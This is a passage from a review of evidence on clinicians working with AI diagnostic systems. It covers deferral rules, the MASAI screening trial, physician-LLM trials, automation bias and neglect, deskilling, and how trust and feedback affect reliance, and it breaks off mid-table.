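For patient *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the correct diagnosis, *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's and *m<sub>i</sub>* is the clinician's. *r<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the algorithm hands the patient to the clinician and 0 if the model decides. Each **1**[…] equals 1 if the diagnosis is wrong and 0 if it is right. The constant *c* is the penalty for using the clinician's time, measured in errors. With *c* = 0.05, handing over 20 patients adds the same penalty as one wrong diagnosis.

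The loss is lowest if the algorithm hands over exactly those patients for whom the clinician's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than *c*. With *c* = 0.05, three patients might look like this:

| Model's chance of being right | Clinician's chance of being right | Expected loss if the model decides | Expected loss if the clinician decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
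| 70% | 85% | 0.30 | 0.20 | Clinician |
| 55% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.55 | Model |
| 90% | 99% | 0.10 | 0.06 | Clinician |

The second patient's scan may be too blurred for anyone to read. An entropy rule would send it to the clinician before any other case, but learning to defer leaves it with the model. Learning to defer sends the third patient to the clinician, even though the model is fairly confident, because the clinician is almost certain to be right.

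Algorithms that improve a model in small steps can't use this loss directly, because it scores each case as either 0 or 1. Developers therefore use a smooth approximation. They also need clinicians' diagnoses for the training cases, as well as the correct ones, so that the algorithm can learn which cases clinicians diagnose well.

Suppose a model would diagnose 900 of 1,000 patients correctly. It hands over 200 of the 1,000 to a clinician, and would have diagnosed only 120 of those correctly.

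| | 800 patients the model keeps | 200 patients it hands over | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides all cases | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Clinicians get 160 of the 200 right | 780 | 160 | 940 |
| Clinicians get 110 of the 200 right | 780 | 110 | 890 |

The handover reduces errors only if the clinicians get more than 120 of these 200 patients right. If they get 160 right, it prevents 40 errors. If they get 110 right, the hospital makes 10 more errors than it would have with the model alone, and it has also paid for the clinicians' time. Clinicians who are less accurate than the model across all 1,000 patients can still improve the total if they get more than 120 of these 200 right.

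Even in the best case, the model is wrong about 20 of the 800 patients it keeps, and no clinician sees them. A network that had learned to recognise a hospital's metal marker could be confident about patients like these. Zhu adds that learning to defer predicts where the model will fail, but not whether a person could correct the error. He wants systems to distinguish cases they can accept, cases where a short question to the clinician would fix the result, and cases they should hand over entirely.

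### Breast screening with AI support

The largest trial, MASAI, combined several of these arrangements. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

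The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the interval's upper limit was 18%, so the result shows that AI support was not unacceptably worse. It doesn't show that AI support prevented interval cancers, because chance could easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.41). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless reported "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it.

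The benefits at the screening itself are clearer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists in the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and that the number of readings fell by 44%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same, and some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

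MASAI is good evidence that AI can help radiologists and save them time. It doesn't show how often they corrected the AI, because the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* offers a hint. The software version used in MASAI gave its highest score, 10, to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening in that study. If radiologists had looked only at mammograms with a score of 10, they would have missed about one in eight of these cancers. But the AI also gave a 10 to 45% of the interval cancers, which screening had not caught. Radiologists and the software seem to miss partly different cancers.

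### Physicians working with language models

Language models alone have often scored higher than clinicians working with or without them. In 2024, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the two groups scored about the same, and that GPT-4 alone did much better than either. The researchers suggested that physicians had written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test these explanations.

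Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to improve collaboration between physicians and AI in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the physician, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis. Of 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis first and 43 wrote down their own answers first. Both groups scored higher than physicians without AI.

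The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the other group on the final diagnosis and next steps, though the overall scores did not differ significantly. After the 43 physicians consulted the AI, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Their scores without AI came from their first answers, so part of the improvement may reflect a second look at the case.

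The AI's second opinion also wasn't fully independent. In a sample of cases where the physician had answered first, the AI's list included all three of her diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, this happened in 3% of cases. A physician who sees her diagnosis on the AI's list may take it as confirmation, although the AI may have been repeating her answer.

LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports a much larger benefit in a trial with 58 Pakistani physicians. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes. Those who could use GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, did far better than those who had only conventional online resources.

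| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% |
| LUMS | 43% | 71% | Higher than physicians with AI |

The scores aren't comparable between trials. Everett and colleagues report the score for AI alone as 90% in their summary and 87% in their results, and the difference between AI alone and physicians with AI was not statistically significant in their trial. Still, none of the three trials shows physicians improving on the AI's average score.

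Averages can hide cases where the physician was essential. In the Pakistani trial, physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases. The lead researcher says these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seems to have missed.

Written cases also favour the AI, because somebody has already collected and arranged the facts. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 language models still did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when they had little information. Digital Health Insights' *AI vs. physicians* (2026) covers a study in *Science* in which a language model outperformed physicians on several tasks. Peter Brodeur, a co-author of the study, said the team was not arguing that AI was ready to replace physicians.

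### A trial with real patients in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients. Clinical officers are trained to diagnose and treat patients but are not physicians. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of the officers to use patient records with a built-in language model and the other 51 to use the records without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days.

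In a primary care trial, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it, according to ReachMD, a medical news service. The difference was not statistically significant. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is at least 0.6 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. But University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the quality of decisions and notes improved with AI support.

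An earlier study of the same organisation's clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Fewer errors don't necessarily make patients healthier, especially if most primary care patients would have recovered anyway. The effect, good or bad, might be larger in a hospital with sicker patients.

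### When the advice is wrong

To see whether clinicians catch errors, researchers have to look separately at cases in which the model is wrong, and some have planted errors for this purpose. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez describes this experiment and an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI marks.

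*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar experiment with language models. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

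Real errors are harder to study. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study in 16 Kenyan clinics, in which a language model gave harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians followed this advice fully or partly in 59% of those encounters.

| Clinicians | Error in the advice | Result with wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Wrong rating of a mammogram | 19.8% rated correctly | 79.7% with correct advice |
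| Very experienced radiologists | Wrong rating of a mammogram | 45.5% rated correctly | 82.3% with correct advice |
| British screening readers | No mark on a cancer | 39% of cancers found | 71% without AI |
| Physicians in Pakistan | Errors in three of six cases | Score of 73.3% over all six | 84.9% with error-free advice |
| Clinicians in Kenya | Harmful recommendation | 41% rejected it | None |

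These results are evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. After adjustment, the difference in the Pakistani trial was 14 percentage points. If the three error-free cases were unaffected, the physicians lost about 28 points on each of the others. Every group received advice, so the trial can't show how the physicians would have done without the AI. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

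Experience helped the radiologists somewhat, but even the most experienced rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion. The percentages may not hold in practice, because the mammogram experiment had far more errors than a real system would and no patient depended on the answers. If the frequent errors made the radiologists more careful, a rare error after months of good advice could be even harder to catch.

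Omissions may be particularly hard to notice. A radiologist can inspect a spot the software has marked, but if it misses a cancer, she has to find it herself, and the lack of a mark suggests that nothing is there. In the Kenyan study, 31.6% of the harmful recommendations left out an important possible diagnosis. The clinicians failed to reject the harmful advice, but follow-up found that no patient had come to harm.

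In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians spot wrong advice by showing them predictions from biased models, some with explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy and that explanations made no difference to their performance. This is evidence against the idea that a clinician and a post-hoc explanation together make an opaque model safe.

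People defer to human experts as well as to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert. But a hospital's model may give the same bad advice to hundreds of clinicians, who would be unlikely to all consult the same mistaken colleague.

### When clinicians ignore good advice

A clinician can also make the model's results worse by rejecting correct advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, about a randomised study of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI had a higher AUC than 78% of them, yet on average they became no more accurate when they could see its output. Rajpurkar attributed this to their giving the output too little weight, which he called automation neglect. In 2024, Yu and colleagues tested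 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and also found no average improvement.

Automation neglect and automation bias need opposite remedies. Urging radiologists to rely on the AI more may lead them to accept more of its errors, while urging caution may lead them to reject more of its good advice. They need a way to tell the good advice from the errors. In Rajpurkar's study, the AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, while uncertain advice made radiologists less accurate. He therefore proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only if they are unsure. Like learning to defer, this depends on the AI not being confidently wrong.

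*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a promising alternative that uses other models as a check. Seventy-two physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

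The result suggests that a warning about a specific case can help where general training did not. But other models may detect an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one that a model makes naturally. If all the models learned the same mistake from similar texts, the light may wrongly show green instead of red.

### Loss of skill

A clinician can only catch a model's errors if she can still do the task herself. Computer-aided detection marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy and helps doctors find more of them. Sánchez reports a trial with 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Whether doctors can catch the software's errors depends partly on how well they can still find growths without it once they are used to it.

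In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI software at four Polish centres, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients.

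There are good reasons to doubt that the software caused the whole drop. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, and they had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Patients in the second period may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, and the season or a longer trend could also have contributed. Three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill would last. Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have paid less attention without it rather than lost the ability to recognise an adenoma.

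A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for a year, then test them all without it. Until someone does this, the Polish result is an early warning. It matters for safety because doctors who have become less observant would be least able to help when the software fails or misses something.

### Whether having taught the model would help

Supporters of iML could object that the clinicians in these trials were unfamiliar with the models whose output they reviewed. A radiologist who has learned a model's typical errors by correcting them may be quicker to question its mistakes.

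Teaching the model could also make a clinician worse at reviewing its output. If the model has learned one of her mistakes, such as overlooking delirium in younger patients, she is unlikely to notice, because she would have made the same error herself. A colleague who did not teach the model might be more likely to notice.

Researchers could test whether teaching a model helps clinicians catch its errors by randomly assigning clinicians either to teach a model or to spend the same time studying a finished one. Both groups would then review the same outputs from the taught model, including some that are wrong. The wrong outputs would need to include errors the teachers had seen during training, which teaching may help them catch, and errors that match the teachers' own misconceptions, which teaching may make them more likely to miss.

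### When a clinician makes the decision safer

A clinician adds most when she knows something the model doesn't. The radiologist in the earlier example recognised a scar because she had a scan from six years before. In the Pakistani trial, physicians did better than the AI on cases where context mattered. In a real consultation, a clinician can also ask another question or examine the patient again, which a model that only receives the record can't do.

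Clinicians can also catch errors more easily when they can check the output without redoing all the work. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped more in imaging than in open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation fits the results, but no trial has tested it directly, and it applies only to findings the software marks, not to those it misses.

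A clinician adds little if she has the same information as a more accurate model. Suppose a model is wrong about 80 patients in 1,000, and she catches 41% of its errors, the share of harmful recommendations that clinicians rejected in Kenya. She prevents about 33 errors. If she wrongly overrules the model for more than 33 (3.6%) of the other 920 patients, the total number of errors rises. Her review could still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are deadly and those she adds are minor, such as unnecessary blood tests.

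A clinician is also unlikely to catch faults that only show up across many patients. A doctor who gets a false alarm from a sepsis model can't tell from that one patient whether the model is wrong in 10% of its alarms or in 88%, as it was in Michigan. Only testing and monitoring reveal such faults, so a clinician's review can't replace them.

A hospital can measure whether review helps there. For a sample of patients, clinicians would record a diagnosis before seeing the model's output and another afterwards, and the hospital would later establish which diagnoses were right. It could then count how many of the model's errors the clinicians caught, how many they accepted, and how often they abandoned a correct diagnosis of their own. Recording the first diagnosis need not take long. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis spent an average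 of 57 seconds more per case, a difference that was not statistically significant.

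## Do clinicians trust such systems, and is the trust deserved?

Asking clinicians whether they trust a model does not measure how many of its errors they accept. A radiologist may describe herself as sceptical of AI and still follow nearly all of its suggestions on a busy night. According to Jackson and colleagues, much of the earlier research aimed to increase clinicians' trust in AI. More trust helps only if the model deserves it, because a doctor who trusts a poor model will pass its errors on to her patients.

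### Stated trust, reliance and appropriate trust

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked people to rate three statements from 1 to 7: that the system performs reliably, that its outputs are as good as a highly competent person's, and that it is easy to follow what it does. They averaged the three ratings, which can hide differences among them. For example, a doctor may find a simple point score easy to follow but unreliable.

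The answers may also reflect feelings about the people behind the system. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues (2025) draw on a workshop with 14 experts in fields such as medicine, law and data science. They conclude that people judge a tool by its reliability, but that trust ultimately depends on human relationships and institutions. For example, a nurse could believe a sepsis score is accurate and still distrust the company that sells it.

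Reliance is what people do with the advice. The simplest measure is how often the clinician's decision agrees with the model's, but this includes cases in which she would have made the same decision anyway. A better method is to record her decision before and after she sees the advice and count how often she switches. For quantities such as drug doses, researchers can calculate the weight she gives to the advice:

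$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{first dose}}{\text{advised dose} - \text{first dose}}$$

If a doctor first plans to give 10 mg, the model advises 20 mg and she settles on 14 mg, the weight is 4/10, or 0.4. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely.

Appropriate trust leads a clinician to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. To measure it, researchers have to know which advice was correct. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct:

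| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Doctor B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

Both doctors follow 80% of the advice, so a simple measure of reliance gives them the same score. But Doctor B follows 80% of the correct advice and 80% of the wrong advice, which means his choices don't depend on whether the advice is right.

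If Doctor B trusted the model blindly, he would respond appropriately in 80 cases instead of 68. More trust can therefore help even if it is indiscriminate, as long as the model is good. If the model were right in only 40 of 100 cases, blind trust would reduce his appropriate responses from 44 to 40. Rejecting wrong advice also doesn't guarantee a correct decision, because the doctor still has to find the right answer.

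Few studies measure enough to make these distinctions. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI advice, each with at least 30 participants. Thirty-three measured performance, 20 measured attitudes such as trust, and 18 measured what the clinicians did with the advice. Only five measured all three, and only two reported specifically how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice.

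### What clinicians say about trusting AI

Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, reviewed 27 studies published between 2020 and 2024. Sixteen were purely qualitative, mostly based on interviews or focus groups, and sample sizes ranged from small groups to more than 1,000 people. The reviewers found eight themes that health workers connect with trust:

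- transparency
- training and familiarity
- ease of use
- clinical reliability
- validation in different settings
- ethics and legal liability
- a design centred on people
- customisation and control

The last theme is the closest to interactive machine learning, but it concerns clinicians adapting a tool to local needs and keeping the final decision, and they can do both without teaching the model. The review also can't show how much each theme matters. A doctor who says in an interview that transparency would increase her trust is predicting her own reaction, and she may be wrong.

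In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Acute Care*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care, and interviewed 11. Of those surveyed, 79% agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases trust (95% confidence interval about 67% to 88%), but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights (35% to 60%). The same share, 79%, thought overreliance on AI could harm patients.

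Their trust also depended on the patient. For stable patients on a ward, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations. This fell to 47% for patients whose condition was getting worse and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. The survey didn't describe the AI as less accurate for sicker patients, so the respondents may have been thinking of the greater harm an error could do. It is reasonable to want more evidence before trusting a model with a seriously ill patient, but it means a trust rating depends on the situation as well as the model.

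These percentages come from a small group of volunteers in one health system, and 35 of the 57 respondents had never used AI in clinical practice. The researchers couldn't calculate a response rate because they also recruited through flyers and word of mouth. The interviews used mock alerts. Several of the researchers were involved in a trial of the same kind of alert, and they acknowledge that this could have made them present such systems too favourably.

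Clinicians elsewhere put more emphasis on who made the system and who is responsible for it. *Is accuracy enough?* (Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 64 staff at Norwegian laboratories that test nerves and muscles, along with 129 patients. Among the staff, 45% expected AI to make diagnoses more accurate, compared with 67% of the patients. Of the staff, 70% worried about responsibility when something goes wrong, and 63% about dependence on AI or a loss of diagnostic skill. Only 8% trusted commercial suppliers to handle health data properly when training AI, whereas 78% trusted public healthcare providers.

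About half of the Norwegian staff said they would trust an AI system more if it came from Norway, and 61% said the same of a system trained on Norwegian data. Training on local data is a good reason for trust if it reduces dataset shift. The developer's nationality is a weaker reason, unless it makes the developer easier to hold to account. Some staff wrote that bad experiences with one AI system had lowered their trust in others. Their distrust could be sensible if those experiences reflect how poorly their hospital chooses software, but it could also lead them to reject a good model.

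Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals. Their trust depended on local validation, transparency, institutional approval and clear accountability. They worried about errors an algorithm makes with confidence, and they wanted AI to assist their judgement, for instance by flagging patients at risk. Like the Norwegian staff, they wanted assurances that clinicians can't get from the model itself, however well they understand it. A hospital has to test the system locally and decide who answers for mistakes.

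None of these surveys and interviews measured whether respondents follow good advice and reject bad. The two 79% figures from Atlanta are compatible, but they also point to a risk. If understanding an output increases trust, an explanation that only seems to provide understanding could increase overreliance.

### What explanations do to trust

Experiments on explanations give a much less consistent picture than the Atlanta clinicians' answers would suggest. Jackson and colleagues found 19 studies that examined explainable AI, which they defined broadly as anything the researchers intended to explain, support or clarify the AI's decisions. These are the results for the studies that measured attitudes or performance:

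| Outcome | Improved or increased | No effect | Worsened or decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-related attitudes (10 studies) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Performance with the AI (13 studies) | 5 | 6 | 2 |

"Trust-related attitudes" includes measures such as confidence in the AI and perceived understanding, so not all ten studies measured trust itself. The table also gives small and large studies equal weight, so it can't provide an average effect. It does show that explanations don't reliably increase trust or performance.

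Trust and performance didn't always change together. One study in the review found that explanations increased trust but worsened performance, while another found that they decreased trust but improved performance. A developer who measured only trust would have misjudged the explanations in both studies.

Clinicians can be right to trust an AI less. In two of the three studies where attitudes became more negative, they did so when the AI explained wrong advice. The clinicians apparently noticed that something was wrong, as supporters of explanations hope they will. In two other studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice.

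But in three studies, clinicians did worse with explanations when the AI was wrong, because the explanations led them to accept more of its errors. Two of these were among the five studies where explanations improved performance overall. Explanations can therefore help with most patients but harm those the model gets wrong, and this harm won't be visible in the average if the model is usually right.

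Clinicians' starting attitudes affected their decisions more consistently than explanations did. In their review, Jackson and colleagues report that clinicians who were more positive about AI, or less confident in themselves, generally followed its advice more often. To the extent that acceptance depends on these attitudes, it doesn't depend on whether the advice is right. The review also found some signs that clinicians could tell good advice from bad. They rated correct advice as more useful than incorrect advice and expressed less confidence in their decisions after wrong advice.

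In four of five studies, experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful than non-experts did. Jackson and colleagues consider this appropriate for experts as a group, who usually have less to gain from advice. But a group can have the right average level of trust while its members accept the wrong recommendations. For example, an expert who rejects half of all advice at random is cautious but isn't separating good advice from bad.

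Showing clinicians the model's level of certainty might help them tell good advice from bad. One study in the review found that this improved their diagnoses overall, but that they did worse when the reported certainty was high, possibly because of automation bias. Another found that clinicians trusted an AI more when they saw figures for its performance. Such figures are a better basis for trust than a persuasive explanation, provided that they come from patients like the clinicians' own.

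The evidence comes almost entirely from artificial settings. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical environments, and in 12 the researchers wrote the AI's advice themselves. Only one followed clinicians' decisions with AI over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance with the AI. A doctor on a ward may learn over several months that a model overestimates the risk for patients with kidney disease, but she has little chance to learn this from an online survey with a few cases.

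### What giving feedback does to trust

Supporters of interactive machine learning might expect people to trust a model more if they can correct it. Honeycutt and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 153 workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers reviewed 90 photographs in which a supposed AI had drawn boxes around human faces. Some corrected the boxes and were told that the system would update itself between rounds. The others only marked each result as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers.

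The researchers had drawn all the boxes in advance, so the corrections did not change the system's performance. They also decided whether its accuracy appeared to rise from 70% to 90%, stay at 80%, or fall from 90% to 70%. People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, regardless of which version they saw. Those who saw it improve noticed, but the researchers found no sign that the improvement removed the effect of making corrections on trust.

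Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors makes them easier to remember. A person who spends ten seconds redrawing a box may remember that mistake better than several correct results that needed only a glance. However, the people who made corrections also believed that the system was learning from them, so either the correcting or this belief could have affected their trust.

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated the effect of correcting the system from the effect of believing that it learns. Their first experiment used the same photographs with 107 Mechanical Turk workers, some of whose answers came from the 2020 study, and kept accuracy at 80% throughout. Some workers corrected the boxes and others only judged them. Within each group, some believed that the system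 was learning and others did not.

The detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that feedback lowered trust on this task. Neither correcting the boxes nor believing in the updates had a statistically significant effect on trust questionnaire scores. People who corrected the boxes did have a more negative view of how the system had changed over time, but their estimates of its accuracy in each round did not differ significantly from those of the others.

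The other two experiments used a task with more room for opinion. A simple model classified passages from textbooks as history or computer science and listed the five words that contributed most to its decision. Some participants corrected the classification, some also chose better words, and some gave no feedback that they thought the model would use. Feedback had no significant effect on trust among 144 Mechanical Turk workers or among 94 computing students.

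Participants in all groups of the text experiments thought that the model became more accurate, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. In the photograph experiment, participants thought that accuracy had fallen when it had not. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, because people can disagree about which words matter most but not about whether a box contains a face. But the experiments also differed in that the text model gave reasons for its decisions, and the researchers never varied subjectivity within a single experiment, so their explanation is a plausible guess. The evidence better supports the conclusion that people can wrongly believe a model is getting better or worse.

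Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues found in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020) that giving a model feedback can also increase trust. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to imagine sorting their boss's emails about hockey and baseball with a model's help. The first experiment had 178 participants and a model that was about 76% accurate, and the second had 180 and a model that was about 94% accurate. Some participants saw which words had influenced the model. Some could correct its labels, some could suggest better words, and some could give no feedback.

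With the weaker model, both kinds of feedback increased trust and explanations reduced it. With the stronger model, neither feedback nor explanations had a clear effect alone, but people who had to suggest words without seeing the words the model relied on trusted it less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanation.

Seeing the influential words seems to have helped people judge both models more accurately in this simple task. Among those who saw these explanations, 81% said the weaker model was not good enough, compared with 26% of those who didn't. For the stronger model, 80% of those who saw explanations considered it good enough, compared with 65% of the others.

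The results of Smith-Renner and colleagues may conflict with those of Honeycutt and colleagues partly because the two teams asked different questions. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the model would incorporate their feedback once they had reviewed 20 emails, then asked whether they would trust it to sort future ones. Some people may have been rating the improved model they expected. Honeycutt and colleagues asked how the system performs, which directs attention to the mistakes people have just corrected.

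The expected improvement was realistic. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied the feedback to the weaker model, corrected labels raised its average accuracy by 7.1 percentage points and suggested words raised it by 9.7. But 47% of the people who had given no feedback also expected that model to improve, and some thought it would learn from its own mistakes. A clinician could wrongly assume that a model that never changes after delivery has learned from her last ten overrides, and stop checking for a fault that is still there.

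### Whether these results carry over to clinicians

The participants in the feedback experiments were online workers and students, not clinicians. They spent between 11 and 24 minutes on average on tasks that most adults can do, and no patient depended on their answers. They had to give feedback, and they never saw a model that had really learned from it. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much a radiologist would trust a model after teaching it for six months.

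The effect of memorable errors could still occur in a hospital. A radiologist who redraws a tumour's outline spends much longer on the model's failures than on its successes, so she might underestimate its accuracy. But she also knows how hard the task is, so missing a barely visible tumour may lower her opinion of the model less than an obvious mistake would. She may also see that the model no longer makes an error she corrected last week, which could restore some of her trust.

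People may accept more advice from a system they have some control over, even if the advice is no better. Honeycutt and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it slightly. They also cite a system for recommending citations, where people who could adjust the settings considered the same recommendations more relevant than people who couldn't, and tended to accept recommendations right after making an adjustment. If clinicians react the same way, a hospital could increase their trust by adding a control that doesn't improve the advice.

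Clinicians may trust a system less if the hospital ignores their feedback. In older research on human teams, cited by Honeycutt and colleagues, people trusted a decision more if the leader considered their views, and less if the leader asked for their views and then ignored them. A hospital that collects corrections for a model it can't update should tell its clinicians that their corrections won't change the model.

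### Pathologists who steered an image search

The best-known study of clinicians steering a model, *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai et al., 2019), found an increase in trust. Pathologists, who diagnose diseases from tissue samples, used a search system that takes an image of a patient's tissue and finds similar images from past patients. A neural network measures the similarity, but its measure may not match what the pathologist needs. For example, it might return samples with the same colour and texture when she is interested in the shape of the glands.

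Cai and colleagues let the pathologists refine a search by selecting the important region of the image, picking out results that were good examples of what they wanted, or asking for more or less of a named feature. Compared with a conventional interface, these tools increased the pathologists' stated trust and helped them find more useful images, without reducing their diagnostic accuracy.

When a result surprised the pathologists, they also changed the search to find out whether they or the algorithm had made a mistake. This matters for appropriate trust because it tests the system's behaviour without relying on an explanation, as the swapped markers did in the COVID-19 experiments. For example, a pathologist who asks for more of a certain gland shape and gets irrelevant images learns something about the system's limits.

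But the pathologists steered individual searches without teaching the network, so the next pathologist would start with the same model. Their higher stated trust also doesn't show that they became better at rejecting misleading images. The study is therefore good evidence that clinicians value control and can use it to investigate a model, but not that their additional trust was deserved.

Later work in which clinicians actually changed a model hasn't settled this. The MEDebiaser study had no comparison group of physicians who didn't correct the model, and the Toronto delirium study claims that involving physicians increased trust but reports no measurement of trust.

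### Trust in a model one has taught

Most research on clinicians' trust concerns advice from a finished model. The factors Jackson and colleagues identified in their 45 studies don't include having taught the model. Teaching could change trust for reasons that don't apply to a finished model. A clinician may value the model more because she put work into it. It may also agree with her more often because it has learned her opinions, and she could mistake this agreement for evidence that both are right.

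Researchers could find out by adding a third role to the comparison suggested earlier, between clinicians who teach a model and clinicians who only study it. They would form groups of three clinicians with similar experience and randomly assign each of them a role:

1. The teacher corrects the model's outputs, and the model learns from the corrections.
2. The corrector sees the same cases and the same versions of the model and also makes corrections, but knows that the model won't use them.
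3. The observer sees the same cases and versions and studies them for the same amount of time without correcting anything.

All three clinicians would then use the teacher's final model on new patients. Comparing teachers with correctors would show the effect of having influenced the model, and comparing correctors with observers would show whether the work of correcting errors changes trust, as Honeycutt and colleagues suspect. The researchers wouldn't have to deceive anyone, and the quality of the final model couldn't explain any differences, since each group of three would use the same one.

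The researchers would measure how often the clinicians followed correct and wrong advice, and would also ask about trust. These invented results show why they need both:

| | Stated trust, from 1 to 7 | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
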